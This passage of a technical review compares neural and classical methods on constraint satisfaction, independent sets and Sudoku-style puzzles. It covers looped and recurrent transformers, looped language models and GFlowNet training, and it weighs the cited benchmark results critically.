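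Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, trained networks on formulas of up to 256 variables near these points. They compared NeuroSAT, now trained to reduce the number of violated clauses, with its successor QuerySAT. In each round, QuerySAT proposes an assignment, computes how badly the assignment violates the clauses, and uses the result to revise its state. This procedure is close to the definition of search as refining candidates by a score.

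The classical methods also refine one assignment. Focused Metropolis search picks a violated clause at random, picks one of its variables, and flips it if this doesn't increase the number of violated clauses. Otherwise, it flips the variable with some small probability. Simulated annealing considers flips of any variable in the formula and accepts fewer bad ones over time.

The table gives the share of solvable test formulas that each method solved. The threshold is the estimated highest number of clauses per variable at which the method still works on very large formulas.

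| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The scores slightly favor focused Metropolis search, because a formula counts as solvable only if some method solved it, and long runs of focused Metropolis search found most of the solutions. But this bias is too small to explain the gap on 4-SAT. The networks were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT took 134 seconds on average, while focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds.

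Learned methods have similar trouble finding large independent sets, which are groups of nodes with no links between them. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compared several learned methods with KaMIS, a classical solver that runs on one processor thread. On random graphs with 300 nodes and an average of 10 links per node, the best learned method found sets of 94.3 nodes on average, and KaMIS found 94.4. With 3,000 nodes and 100 links per node, the best learned method reached 194 and KaMIS 201.5. A greedy rule that always picks the node with the fewest remaining links reached 184, beating one of the learned methods.

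KaMIS adds nodes to its set and removes them when that allows a larger set. Some of the networks returned a whole set at once, and others added nodes but never removed any. On graphs with 3,000 nodes and 30 links per node, a short local search enlarged the set returned by one of the whole-set networks from 413 nodes to 443, but KaMIS reached 493.

Researchers can also put a network inside a classical solver to guide its choices. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark collection, notes that such hybrids keep the solver's guarantees, because the solver still checks every result.

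### Learned tables for variable elimination

Cheng and colleagues work on posterior queries directly. Their system, In-Context Graphical Inference, follows variable elimination, which removes one variable at a time and can produce huge intermediate tables. A neural network predicts a compressed version of each table as a chain of small matrices. A table over 30 yes/no variables has about a billion entries, while the compressed version needs about 15,000 numbers with matrices of the size used in the experiments. The network takes one step per variable, and Cheng and colleagues say they do not claim to fit #P-hard computation into a single forward pass.

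On problems from a 2022 inference competition, the system had an average error of 0.020, compared with 0.041 for the best earlier learned method, 0.077 for standard belief propagation, and 0.150 for a six-layer network that answered in one pass. These results support the claim that sequential steps improve posterior estimates, though the methods differ in more than their number of steps.

The results on spin glasses are harder to interpret. If no variable has a built-in bias toward either value, flipping every variable leaves the probability of an assignment unchanged, so every exact posterior is 0.5. A third of the fully connected spin glasses had no such bias, and the description of the lattice versions mentions none. Always answering 0.5 would produce no error on problems without a bias, yet the one-pass network had an average error of 0.425 on one set of lattices. Some of that error may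 come from inaccurate reference answers, which Cheng and colleagues had to estimate by sampling.

They also claim to prove that errors in the compressed tables at most add up if the system rescales each table to sum to 1, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose one table gives a variable's two values the weights 0.999 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The products are equal, so each value has posterior probability 0.5. If compression changes the first table to 0.9999 and 0.0001, a total error of 0.0018, the first value's posterior probability becomes 0.909. Conflicting evidence magnifies small errors for the same reason that rare evidence makes approximate inference hard.

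### Limits on local algorithms

After t rounds of message passing, a node's state depends only on nodes within t links of it. An algorithm with a constant number of rounds is therefore local, and mathematicians have proved limits on what local algorithms can find.

The best-known result concerns independent sets in random graphs with n nodes and d links per node. When n and d are very large, the biggest independent set has about 2n ln(d)/d nodes, and a simple greedy method finds one about half that size. Gamarnik and Sudan proved that local algorithms cannot get close to the maximum, and Rahman and Virág proved that such algorithms cannot do better than half the maximum.

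The proofs use the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, it means that any two near-maximum sets overlap either a lot or a little, never by an intermediate amount. Suppose a local algorithm gives each node a random number and turns these numbers into a near-maximum set. Running it again with entirely new numbers gives a set that overlaps little with the first. If we instead replace the numbers a few at a time, each replacement affects only nearby nodes, so the set changes gradually from the first to the second. At some point its overlap with the first set must be intermediate, which means the algorithm has failed to produce a near-maximum set.

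Skenderi and colleagues note that these limits do not apply when the number of rounds grows with the size of the graph. On realistic graphs, the limits may stop applying even sooner. In a graph with a million nodes and 100 links per node, a node can receive information from most of the graph in three rounds. The formulas are also inaccurate at such sizes. With 10,000 nodes and 100 links per node, n ln(d)/d is 461, but in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, KaMIS found independent sets of 671 nodes and the greedy rule found sets of 614.

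Random formulas have similar transitions. As clauses are added, the solutions split into many separate clusters, at about 3.86 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.38 for 4-SAT. Focused Metropolis search still works at 9.8 on 4-SAT, so clustering does not stop every algorithm. The two networks fail on 4-SAT before clustering begins, at 9.1 and about 8.1 clauses per variable, which suggests a weakness in what they learned rather than a fundamental barrier.

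### How many rounds hard instances need

In a 3-SAT formula with 4.2 clauses per variable, each variable shares clauses with about 25 others, so information can travel between most pairs of 256 variables in two or three rounds. Yet when Skenderi and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for a fixed 32 rounds, performance dropped as formulas grew. Running 2N rounds for N variables gave much better results, and a fixed 512 rounds worked equally well up to N = 256. The network apparently uses the extra rounds to settle on one consistent assignment, not to collect more information.

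Classical methods have the same need. Survey propagation, a relative of belief propagation, estimates how strongly the clauses force each variable toward true or false, fixes the most strongly forced variable and repeats on the smaller formula. For graph coloring, Skenderi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds of belief propagation before fixing each node, so a graph of 256 nodes can take 256,000 rounds. Fixing a constant fraction of the nodes at once was much faster but found far fewer solutions.

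With one layer per round, a typical transformer could fit only a few dozen rounds into a forward pass, far fewer than the 2,048 the networks used on formulas with 1,024 variables. But the experiments do not show how the required number of rounds grows with the number of variables, N, because Skenderi and colleagues chose 2N rounds in advance. A different learned procedure might need fewer. Even with 2N rounds, the networks did worse on formulas larger than those in training, so more rounds cannot make up for a poorly learned step.

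A predictor could still gain a lot from such a loop. Suppose half of the formulas in its training queries are satisfiable and shallow features give no hint which ones. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit per query. A loop as good as QuerySAT on 3-SAT would find a solution for 92.4 percent of the satisfiable formulas. When it found none, the calibrated probability that the formula is satisfiable would be 0.07. The average loss over all queries would be 0.2 bits, or 0.54 bits with QuerySAT's success rate on 4-SAT. But these networks had the loop from the start, and a predictor with ordinary layers would have to develop one during training.

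## Recurrent networks and adaptive depth on multi-step queries

NeuroSAT and its successors work on a graph of variables and clauses, so their designers fixed in advance which nodes exchange messages. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained ordinary transformer layers in a loop on puzzles, without showing them intermediate steps. Some of these studies also train a plain network that answers in one pass, which makes it possible to test whether iteration helps on multi-step queries.

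Sudoku is the usual test of recurrent networks on multi-step queries. As a posterior query, a puzzle has a uniform prior over completed grids and the given digits as evidence. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so the posterior gives probability 1 to one digit in each empty cell. Conventional programs solve these puzzles quickly, so the queries are serial rather than infeasible.

### Weight-tied loops and fixed points

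A weight-tied recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly to a set of numbers called its state. Two layers applied 300 times do as much sequential computation as 600 layers, but the network stores weights for only two. As in message passing with shared weights, the network can run for any number of rounds.

A deep equilibrium model defines its answer through the state that another round would leave unchanged,

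z* = f(z*, u),

where u is the input and f is the repeated block. If f always brings two different states closer together, by a factor of q below 1 or better, there is exactly one such state and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The remaining error shrinks by at least that factor in each round. Cutting it by a factor of 10,000 takes up to 14 rounds for q = 0.5 and 57 for q = 0.85. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, measured loops with about these values. Small image classifiers with q near 0.5 settled in 10 to 20 rounds, and a network for 4 × 4 Sudokus with q near 0.85 took 40 to 60.

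The fixed point also reduces the memory needed for training. Suppose the loop is z ← wz + u, with a single weight w. It settles at z* = u/(1 − w), and the derivative of z* with respect to w is z*/(1 − w). A program can compute this from the final state without storing the earlier rounds. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped puzzle solver that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a cruder method that differentiates only its last updates. In this example, that drops the factor 1/(1 − w), which makes the gradient 6.7 times too small at w = 0.85.

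Requiring every step to bring states closer together limits what a loop can compute, so Salvatori and Forasassi relax that requirement in their full-size Sudoku network, allowing a gain of about 1.25 per round. Plain iteration can then overshoot. For example, z ← −1.25z + u moves further from its fixed point each round. Averaging each new state with the old one gives z ← −0.125z + 0.5u, which quickly settles at the same point. They use this kind of averaging at test time. But a single fixed point is no longer guaranteed, so the answer can depend on where the loop starts.

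### Learned halting

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes how the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor to HRM, decides when to stop working on a puzzle during training. The model works in segments of many rounds each. After every segment, an extra output called the halting head estimates whether the current answer is exactly right. It is trained with the log score, so its best output is the probability that the answer is correct given the network's state. Training moves on to another puzzle when this estimate rises above one half, or after 16 segments. In a tenth of cases, the model must first run a random minimum number of segments.

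The halting head could let a network spend more steps on harder puzzles, but the two large comparisons of these models, one of them by Glass and colleagues, do not test this. Both switch halting off at test time and run every puzzle for the full number of segments, so their accuracies measure the value of depth in general, not the gain from adapting depth to the query. Glass and colleagues mention a follow-up in which Dillon (2026) ran several copies of a model on each puzzle and kept the answer of the first to halt. This method reached 97 percent on a hard Sudoku benchmark, so the halting time apparently contains information about whether an answer is right.

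### Sudoku with and without a loop

HRM has two recurrent modules of four transformer layers each. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once from the result, and an output layer computes the answer from the slow state. TRM uses a single two-layer network for both updates. In both models, training compares the answer with the correct solution after every segment, adjusts the weights and carries the state over to the next segment. Training uses no worked solutions, but it gives the network feedback at up to 16 points in the loop.

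On Sudoku, each segment of TRM applies its two-layer network 21 times, so 16 segments apply 672 layers in sequence. The original papers reported that HRM solved 55.0 percent of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, and that TRM solved 87.4 percent. Both models were trained on 1,000 puzzles with about 1,000 transformed copies of each.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared these models with a dense control, an eight-layer transformer that makes one pass. They also included the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), another looped transformer, and a model of their own. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved completely, with two attempts allowed on ARC-AGI-1.

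| | Dense control | HRM | TRM | URM | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic, familiar results | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
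| Parameters | not given | 27M | 7M | 7M | 13.6M |
| Layers applied per segment | 8 (one pass) | 24 | 42 | 42 | 48 |

On Sudoku, one-pass networks do much worse than networks that loop. Counting only complete solutions can exaggerate the difference, because one wrong cell fails the whole board, but one-pass networks also do badly cell by cell. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a plain transformer got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. A network that split its probability evenly between two digits in each of 30 cells would lose 30 bits per puzzle compared with exact answers, so training on such puzzles creates a strong incentive to iterate.

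However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because with 16 segments the 13.6-million-parameter model does 96 times as much computation per answer as the dense control. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe the control as a check on recurrence, without matched compute. Parameter count is unlikely to explain the control's low score. HRM also stores eight layers and has 27 million parameters, so a control of the same width would have about 27 million too, twice as many as the best model in the table.

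Shakhvalieva and colleagues' 98.4 percent on Sudoku is also not comparable with results from the original setting of 1,000 training puzzles, because they trained on the full set, which has 3.8 million puzzles according to Glass and colleagues. Their figures for TRM on Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1, 87.4 and 44.6, are identical to the published ones. That would be surprising if they had retrained TRM on different Sudoku data, so the table may mix retrained and published results.

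Glass and colleagues kept the original 1,000 puzzles and gave TRM and their own model, STRM, the same number of parameters and the same compute. STRM replaces TRM's two states with one, which it updates as

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (network output),

where the rate a ranges from 1 for the fastest parts of the state to 1/49 for the slowest. Only the slower half feeds the answer. They also trained two models, FPRM and SFPRM, that iterate toward a fixed point.

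| Model | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 88.3% | 77.3% |
| STRM | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| FPRM | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| SFPRM | 73.6% | 14.7% |

The fixed-point papers had reported much better results with more resources. FPRM, for example, reached 94.2 percent on the same puzzles but used up to 35,000 network applications per test puzzle, about 100 times as many as STRM.

Running STRM for more segments at test time, without retraining, also helped. It solved 85.1 percent of the puzzles with 8 segments, 91.2 percent with 16, 94.8 percent with 32 and 96.7 percent with 64. The gain from 16 to 64 segments is good evidence that the extra iteration helps on the harder puzzles, because only the number of segments changed.

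Other recent models nearly solve the benchmark. Glass and colleagues list accuracies of 98.75 percent for a probabilistic version of TRM that selects among many noisy runs, and 99.90 percent for a network that repeatedly removes noise from a candidate solution. They note that the highest accuracies in this literature come from many parallel runs, while their own come from a single run.

### Tasks with a controllable number of steps

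Conway's Game of Life is a cleaner test of serial computation than Sudoku, because each query specifies the number of steps. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave the networks a starting grid and a number k, up to 50, and asked for the grid after k steps.

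HRM and TRM did no better than the dense control, at 5.0 and 7.1 percent compared with 8.2. Both had loops, and the task has an obvious iterative solution, but they did not learn it in training. URM and the new model did much better.

Even in the new model, one training run reached its best accuracy after three to five segments of the loop, or 144 to 240 layers, and further segments did not help. At the best checkpoint, accuracy was 65.9 percent on grids 10 steps past the training horizon and 66.0 percent on grids within it. A general simulator with enough layers would also be about equally accurate on both, but it should solve far more than two thirds of the grids.

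The arithmetic task is closer to search. The network sees an expression's result and the expression with its operators hidden, and has to recover the operators. Given the operands 3, 4 and 2 and the result 14, it could answer (3 + 4) × 2. An expression with eight numbers has 4⁷, or 16,384, possible assignments of operators. All the looped models did well on results in the training range, 0 to 101, where the dense control solved 78.5 percent. For results from 102 to 201, the control fell to 7.5 percent and TRM to 36.2 percent. The drops suggest that most of these networks learned regularities of the training range along with, or instead of, a general procedure.

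On mazes, such comparisons can depend heavily on details unrelated to depth. The task is to mark a shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the original program breaks ties by a fixed rule. TRM's training code rotated and reflected mazes together with their paths, which can violate that rule. Glass and colleagues found that TRM solved 11.7 percent of test mazes when trained on these copies and 84.6 percent when trained without any copies. After they recomputed the paths, TRM reached 94.5 percent at its best checkpoint, which is higher than both the 80.0 percent that Shakhvalieva and colleagues report for TRM and the 84.7 percent they report for their own model.

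### ARC-AGI-1

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The dense control solved 33.5 percent of the tasks within two attempts, compared with 40.3 percent for HRM and 44.6 percent for TRM. With one attempt, it trailed HRM by only about one percentage point. A loop helps here too, but much less than on Sudoku.

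Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a publicly released TRM checkpoint step by step. It solved 38.25 percent of 400 tasks after the first recursion step and 40.50 percent after the fourth, so the first step gives 94.4 percent of the final accuracy and the later ones add a net nine tasks. Running the loop for six steps changed nothing. Most of the improvement came from running the model on 1,000 transformed versions of each task and taking the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 29.25 to 40.00 percent, a gain of 43 tasks.

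Roye-Azar and colleagues restrict these conclusions to one checkpoint and one dataset. Another of their results helps explain why the loop matters so little. The model turns each task's identifier into a learned vector. When they replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe the training method behind this. The example pairs for a task are part of the network's training data, and the network does not receive them at test time. The learned numbers for the task are the only link between the pairs and the test grid. Gradient descent therefore infers the rule during training, and the forward computation only has to apply it. This leaves little inference for a loop to do when the query arrives, so ARC-AGI-1 under this method is weak evidence for or against the idea that hard inference rewards iteration.

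### Chain depth

If loops help because answers depend on long chains of deductions, puzzles with longer chains should need more loops. Salvatori and Forasassi tested this by measuring each puzzle's chain depth, the number of rounds a reference solver needs to complete the board. In each round, the solver fills every cell that has only one possible digit, and every cell that is the only place left for some digit in its row, column or box. If it finds no such cell, it copies one digit from the solution, which also counts as a round.

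Suppose filling cell A leaves only one possible digit for cell B, and filling B does the same for C. Those three deductions have to happen in order, so the board has a chain depth of at least three. Twenty cells that the given digits already determine can all be filled in one round.

The 18,000 test boards came from Sudoku-hard, a collection separate from Sudoku-Extreme, and had 17 to 34 given digits. The median chain depth was 7. The two deduction rules alone completed 88.5 percent of the boards. For the rest, chain depth understates the difficulty, because a real solver cannot copy digits from the solution and would have to use other rules or guess.

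The networks in this study use predictive coding, a training method in which each layer predicts the next layer's activity and the network adjusts its activities until the prediction errors are small. Salvatori and Forasassi joined the ends of a short chain of layers into a loop. They proved that if every layer brings states closer together, the loop settles at the fixed point of the corresponding deep equilibrium model. The standard version has 1.1 million parameters and ran for up to 1,500 rounds, called sweeps. The number of sweeps it needed to solve a board for good rose strongly with the board's chain depth (rank correlation 0.85). On hard boards, it was still improving after 500 sweeps.

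This correlation is consistent with a loop that carries out deductions roughly in order, but it doesn't prove that the network works this way. Boards with longer chains may also be harder in other ways, and any method that converges more slowly on harder boards would give a similar correlation. The calculation also leaves out boards that the network never solved.

The second version works in stages, a structure based on HRM and TRM. Each stage runs the loop until it settles, then passes its answer to the next stage. This version has only 105,000 parameters but solved more boards.

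| | Standard | With stages |
|---|---|---|
| All boards, one attempt | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| Chain depth 15 or more, one attempt | 18% | 45% |
| All boards, 1,024 attempts | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Chain depth 15 or more, 1,024 attempts | 87% | 95% |

In this version, the stage at which a board was solved depended only weakly on chain depth (correlation 0.32), and 80 percent of the boards were solved at the first stage. The solver could still be working through most chains step by step, because the first stage alone runs 600 iterations of a fixed-point search, and counting stages cannot detect steps within a stage.

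### What happens inside the loop

A recurrent network that solves Sudokus might propagate constraints by filling cells that the current digits force, guess complete grids until one fits, or revise a draft piece by piece. Rodrigues and Kang changed the internal states of the released HRM model and observed the effect on its answers.

In the first comparison, transformers with a loop but only one state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, and one did slightly better. The networks without a loop over the puzzle did not improve over 16 steps. HRM's performance therefore does not come from its division into fast and slow modules, which agrees with the experiments of Shakhvalieva and colleagues.

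On Sudoku, HRM's slow state seems to hold a draft of the solution:

- Freezing the slow state after its first update lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing it around the eighth step cost little. Freezing the fast state had almost no effect.
- Moving a later slow state to an earlier step slightly improved the answer, and moving an earlier one to a later step made it worse.
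- Inserting the slow state from another puzzle pushed the answer toward that other puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits.

On mazes, by contrast, the path was mostly complete after the first update, and the fast state carried it. From the fourth step onward, replacing this state with one from another maze reduced the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 percent.

Rodrigues and Kang then looked for signs of constraint propagation. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's internal state, predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. But removing the directions the probes used affected the answers no more than removing random directions. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 strongest features lowered the share of correct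 cells by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

They conclude that HRM performs "constraint-aware iterative refinement" of a puzzle-specific solution. The experiments on the slow state support the refinement claim well. The claim of constraint awareness is less secure because it rests mainly on the probes, and the removal tests found no evidence that the network uses what the probes detected.

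The network may still be guessing. Rodrigues and Kang cite Ren and Liu (2026), who argue that HRM is a structured guesser and improve its Sudoku accuracy by letting an ensemble vote. A smooth rise in average accuracy with each step doesn't show whether the network is guessing, because the average would also rise smoothly if each board jumped from a wrong grid to the right one at a different step.

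The predictive-coding networks also give some evidence of guessing. The 1,024 attempts in their results are copies of the same board with the nine digits relabeled. Relabeling doesn't change the logic, so a reliable deductive solver would succeed on all copies or none. The standard network solved 68.2 percent of boards with one copy and 97.2 percent when an answer could be chosen from 1,024, so its success often depended on how the digits were labeled. Salvatori and Forasassi choose the copy on which the network's output is most confident, without checking the rules of Sudoku, and this works almost as well as knowing which answer is right. The selection is a search, but ordinary code performs it outside the network. HRM also has no actions to choose, unlike the recurrent game-playing agents that researchers have examined for signs of planning.

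### Looped language models

Puzzle solvers train only on multi-step queries, but a general predictor would train on a mixture of these and other queries. Language models give some indication of how much a loop helps on such a mixture.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping a model N times takes about N times as much training compute, so it should be compared with a larger ordinary model trained with the same compute. By that standard, Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs 32 loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters.

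Gao and colleagues' own model, Loopie, runs each layer twice before passing the result to the next layer. It stores 27 layers, compared with 48 in the ordinary model they tested it against. They used the saved memory to process more text at once, which sped up training, and then widened the layers until a training step took as long as in the ordinary model. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reading and commonsense reasoning passed the ordinary model's after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed higher until training ended at 800 billion.

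The result is weaker evidence for iteration than it may seem. The two models took equally long to train, but Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from using the hardware more efficiently. Loopie runs its 27 layers twice, for 54 in sequence, barely more than the ordinary model's 48. Every query gets exactly two rounds, so the loop does not adapt to difficulty.

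The gains from looping also shrank quickly. In small models, looping compared best with adding ordinary layers at two loops, and with more loops it fell further behind the same number of extra layers. Gao and colleagues note that more loops may still be worthwhile when computation at query time is plentiful or adaptive.

They also found that, after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training, repeating each layer immediately works better than repeating the whole stack. Most algorithms need the whole stack to repeat, because a result from the last layer has to return to the first before the next round can use it. If long internal algorithms helped predict text, one might expect repeating the whole stack to work better.

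Salvatori and Forasassi measured how many rounds individual tokens need. They trained a single looped transformer block with 8.7 million parameters on two text collections and recorded when the loss on each token settled. On simple children's stories, the median token took three to four rounds. On Wikipedia articles, the median was 6 to 11 rounds, and 95 percent of tokens had settled after 9 to 16. The number of rounds varied with the text, but nearly all tokens needed no more rounds than an ordinary language model has layers. A model this small probably misses many of the harder predictions in the text, and a larger one might use more rounds on them.

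### Spreading the steps across layers

A network without a loop can also give each step its own layers, as the networks that multiplied rotations did. The 13.6-million-parameter Sudoku model applies 768 layers per answer, each with about 3.4 million weights. Giving every one of those layers its own weights would take about 2.6 billion weights, nearly 200 times as many as the model has.

Ordinary layers also have to learn the same step separately at every depth. If the third layer learns to spot a forced digit, the seventh cannot reuse that skill, whereas a looped model applies it in every round. This may partly explain why looped models do so well after training on only 1,000 distinct puzzles.

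On the other hand, separate layers can do different things. The small-model comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which extra layers beat extra loops, suggests that this helps more on ordinary text than repeating the same layers. If so, a network trained mostly on text would tend to use its layers for many different short computations. As with NeuroSAT, none of these studies tests whether a network without a built-in loop develops a repeated procedure across its layers.

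### Loops that gradient descent does not find

A network may be able to represent an iterative solution that training never finds. Parity is the standard example. Suppose the answer to a query is whether an unknown subset of 40 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A loop could read the bits one at a time and flip a running answer whenever a relevant bit is 1. But there are 2⁴⁰ subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs. As in the example of the forty links, a network that finds 19 of 20 relevant bits therefore predicts the answer no better than one that finds none.

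Gaussian elimination could identify the subset from a little over 40 correct examples. Gradient descent cannot use the examples this way because it follows averages over the data, like the statistical query algorithms discussed earlier with the planted clique. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm learns parities.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied where training gets stuck in tree tensor networks, which combine inputs by multiplication along a tree and can represent any parity with few weights. They proved that these networks have no bad local minima among solutions with the smallest possible weights, and that from any imperfect solution some path lowers the loss without raising it along the way. Training gets stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat in every direction.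 For a parity of n bits, moving a small distance t away from a half-learned solution lowers the loss by at most an amount proportional to t^(n/2). With n = 40 and t = 0.1, that factor is 10⁻²⁰, far too small for ordinary training to follow.

Parity is a worst case, and tree tensor networks are not looped transformers. In practice, gradient descent did find loops that solve Sudoku, as it did with NeuroSAT. But the experiments also show how easily it can find a solution that only fits the training puzzles well. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging from STRM, the network solved 99.3 percent of its training puzzles but only 55.0 percent of new ones. Fitting the training set was apparently easier than learning a procedure that works on any board.

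On the arithmetic task, Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the network, data and number of rounds fixed and varied only how far back through the loop training sends its corrections. One setting solved 99.6 percent of problems in the familiar range but 8.8 percent of those with larger results. Another solved 96.3 percent and 71.2 percent, respectively. Both could have learned a better general procedure, but only the second came close to it. Each setting had a single training run, and results varied erratically between neighboring settings, so chance may explain some of the difference.

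They also trained one looped network on four of the tasks together, which is closer to what a general predictor does. The network had 27.3 million parameters, twice as many as the models trained on single tasks. At the last check, it solved 28.2 percent of the arithmetic problems, less than 0.1 percent of the Game of Life grids, and none of the Sudokus or mazes, though it predicted 87.5 percent of the maze tokens correctly. It had lowered its loss by matching common local patterns, but had not learned procedures that solve whole problems. Shakhvalieva and colleagues stopped this run at epoch 300 of a planned 2,000, and they say that too little training, too small a network or an unbalanced mixture of data could each account for the failure.

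## GFlowNets on targets with many separated modes

Many posteriors spread their probability over a huge number of separate explanations, unlike a proper Sudoku, where a looped network only has to settle on one solution. A predictor can estimate how probable a statement is under such a posterior by drawing explanations in proportion to their probability and reporting the fraction in which the statement is true. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that learns to draw these samples through a series of small choices.

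### Flows and trajectory balance

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding atoms to a molecule or bits to a string. At each step, the network's policy takes the partial object and gives probabilities for the possible next steps. Training aims to make the probability of finishing with object x proportional to a positive reward R(x). For a posterior, R(x) can be the prior probability of x times the probability of the evidence given x. Both are usually easy to compute, and training doesn't require knowing Z, the sum of R(x) over all x, in advance. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the theory, applies the method to posteriors over the graph of a Bayesian network.

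The name comes from an analogy with water. An amount Z enters at the empty object and splits at every step, and an amount R(x) arrives at each finished object x. Let F(s) be the flow through a partial object s. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) is the share of F(s) that continues to s′. Several routes may lead to s′, and the backward policy P_B(s | s′) is the share of F(s′) that came from s. The flow from s to s′ is therefore

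F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′).

Multiplying these equations along a complete path cancels the flow through every partial object in between and leaves

Z × ∏ P_F = R(x) × ∏ P_B.

This is the trajectory-balance condition. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned it into a loss, the squared logarithm of the ratio of its left side to its right side. The network learns an estimate of Z together with its policy. They proved that if the loss is zero on every path, the policy samples in proportion to R. Earlier losses compared flows at single steps or states, so information about a reward took many updates to reach the first choices.

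Suppose the objects are two-bit strings, written from left to right, with rewards of 4 for 00, 1 for 01, 1 for 10 and 4 for 11. The total Z is 10. Only one path leads to each string, so every P_B is 1. Each first bit carries a flow of 5, so the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. After a 0, it adds another 0 with probability 4/5 = 0.8. The string 00 therefore gets probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is its reward divided by Z, and the condition holds because 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.

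### Modes that training misses

In the simplest setup, the network trains on objects it samples itself. Suppose the two-bit network has come to choose 1 as the first bit only once in a million samples, and its estimate of Z is 5. Paths that start with 0 are almost perfectly balanced, since 5 × 1 × 0.8 = 4. The loss on 11 is (ln 10⁻⁶)², or about 191, but this path is sampled so rarely that the average loss is only 0.0002, even though the network is missing half of the target's probability.

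*Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes how this problem reinforces itself. The network mostly samples modes that are easy to reach, which makes it visit them even more often, while the gradient from other modes shrinks as the network becomes less likely to sample them.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a minimal example. The policy moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The reward is 101 for stopping at either end and 1 for stopping anywhere else. The rewards sum to 300, so about a third of samples should come from the far end. But a network that initially has a 50% chance of stopping at each state reaches the far end only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ tries.

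GFlowNet training can progress in jumps. In a four-mode grid that *GFlowState* (2026) examined, the network found one mode after around 4,500 training iterations and two more after around 5,000.

### Off-policy training

The balance condition holds on every path, so a GFlowNet can train on paths from any source. It needs no correction for how the paths arose, provided that every path has some chance of appearing. Researchers have used this freedom in several ways:

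- Tempering flattens the policy's probabilities when it generates training samples.
- Random exploration replaces a small share of the policy's choices with random ones.
- Replay trains again on stored objects, favoring those with a high reward or a high loss.
- Local search undoes the last few steps of a finished object, rebuilds it, and decides by a fixed rule whether to keep the new version.

Replay can only repeat objects the network has already found, and local search mostly stays near them. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi et al., 2024) therefore trains a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, whose reward is high where the first network's loss is high. This reward gives 20 times the weight to objects that the first network samples too rarely. If the high-loss objects follow a pattern the Teacher can learn, it can lead training to objects neither network has sampled.

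The experiments used hypergrids, a standard benchmark. The agent starts in one corner of a grid and at each step either increases one coordinate by one or stops. The reward is about 2 in cells near the corners, about 0.1 in the middle, and 0.00001 in most of the rest. The highest-reward cells form four separate blocks in two dimensions and 16 in four dimensions. The table gives the average number of these blocks that each method found.

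| Training samples | 256 × 256 grid (2,601 top cells) | 16⁴ grid (81 top cells) | 32⁴ grid (1,296 top cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples only | 734 | 7 | 17 |
| Plus 1% random choices | 673 | 7 | 24 |
| Plus replay by reward | 2,165 | 39 | 120 |
| Plus replay by loss | 2,055 | 16 | 47 |
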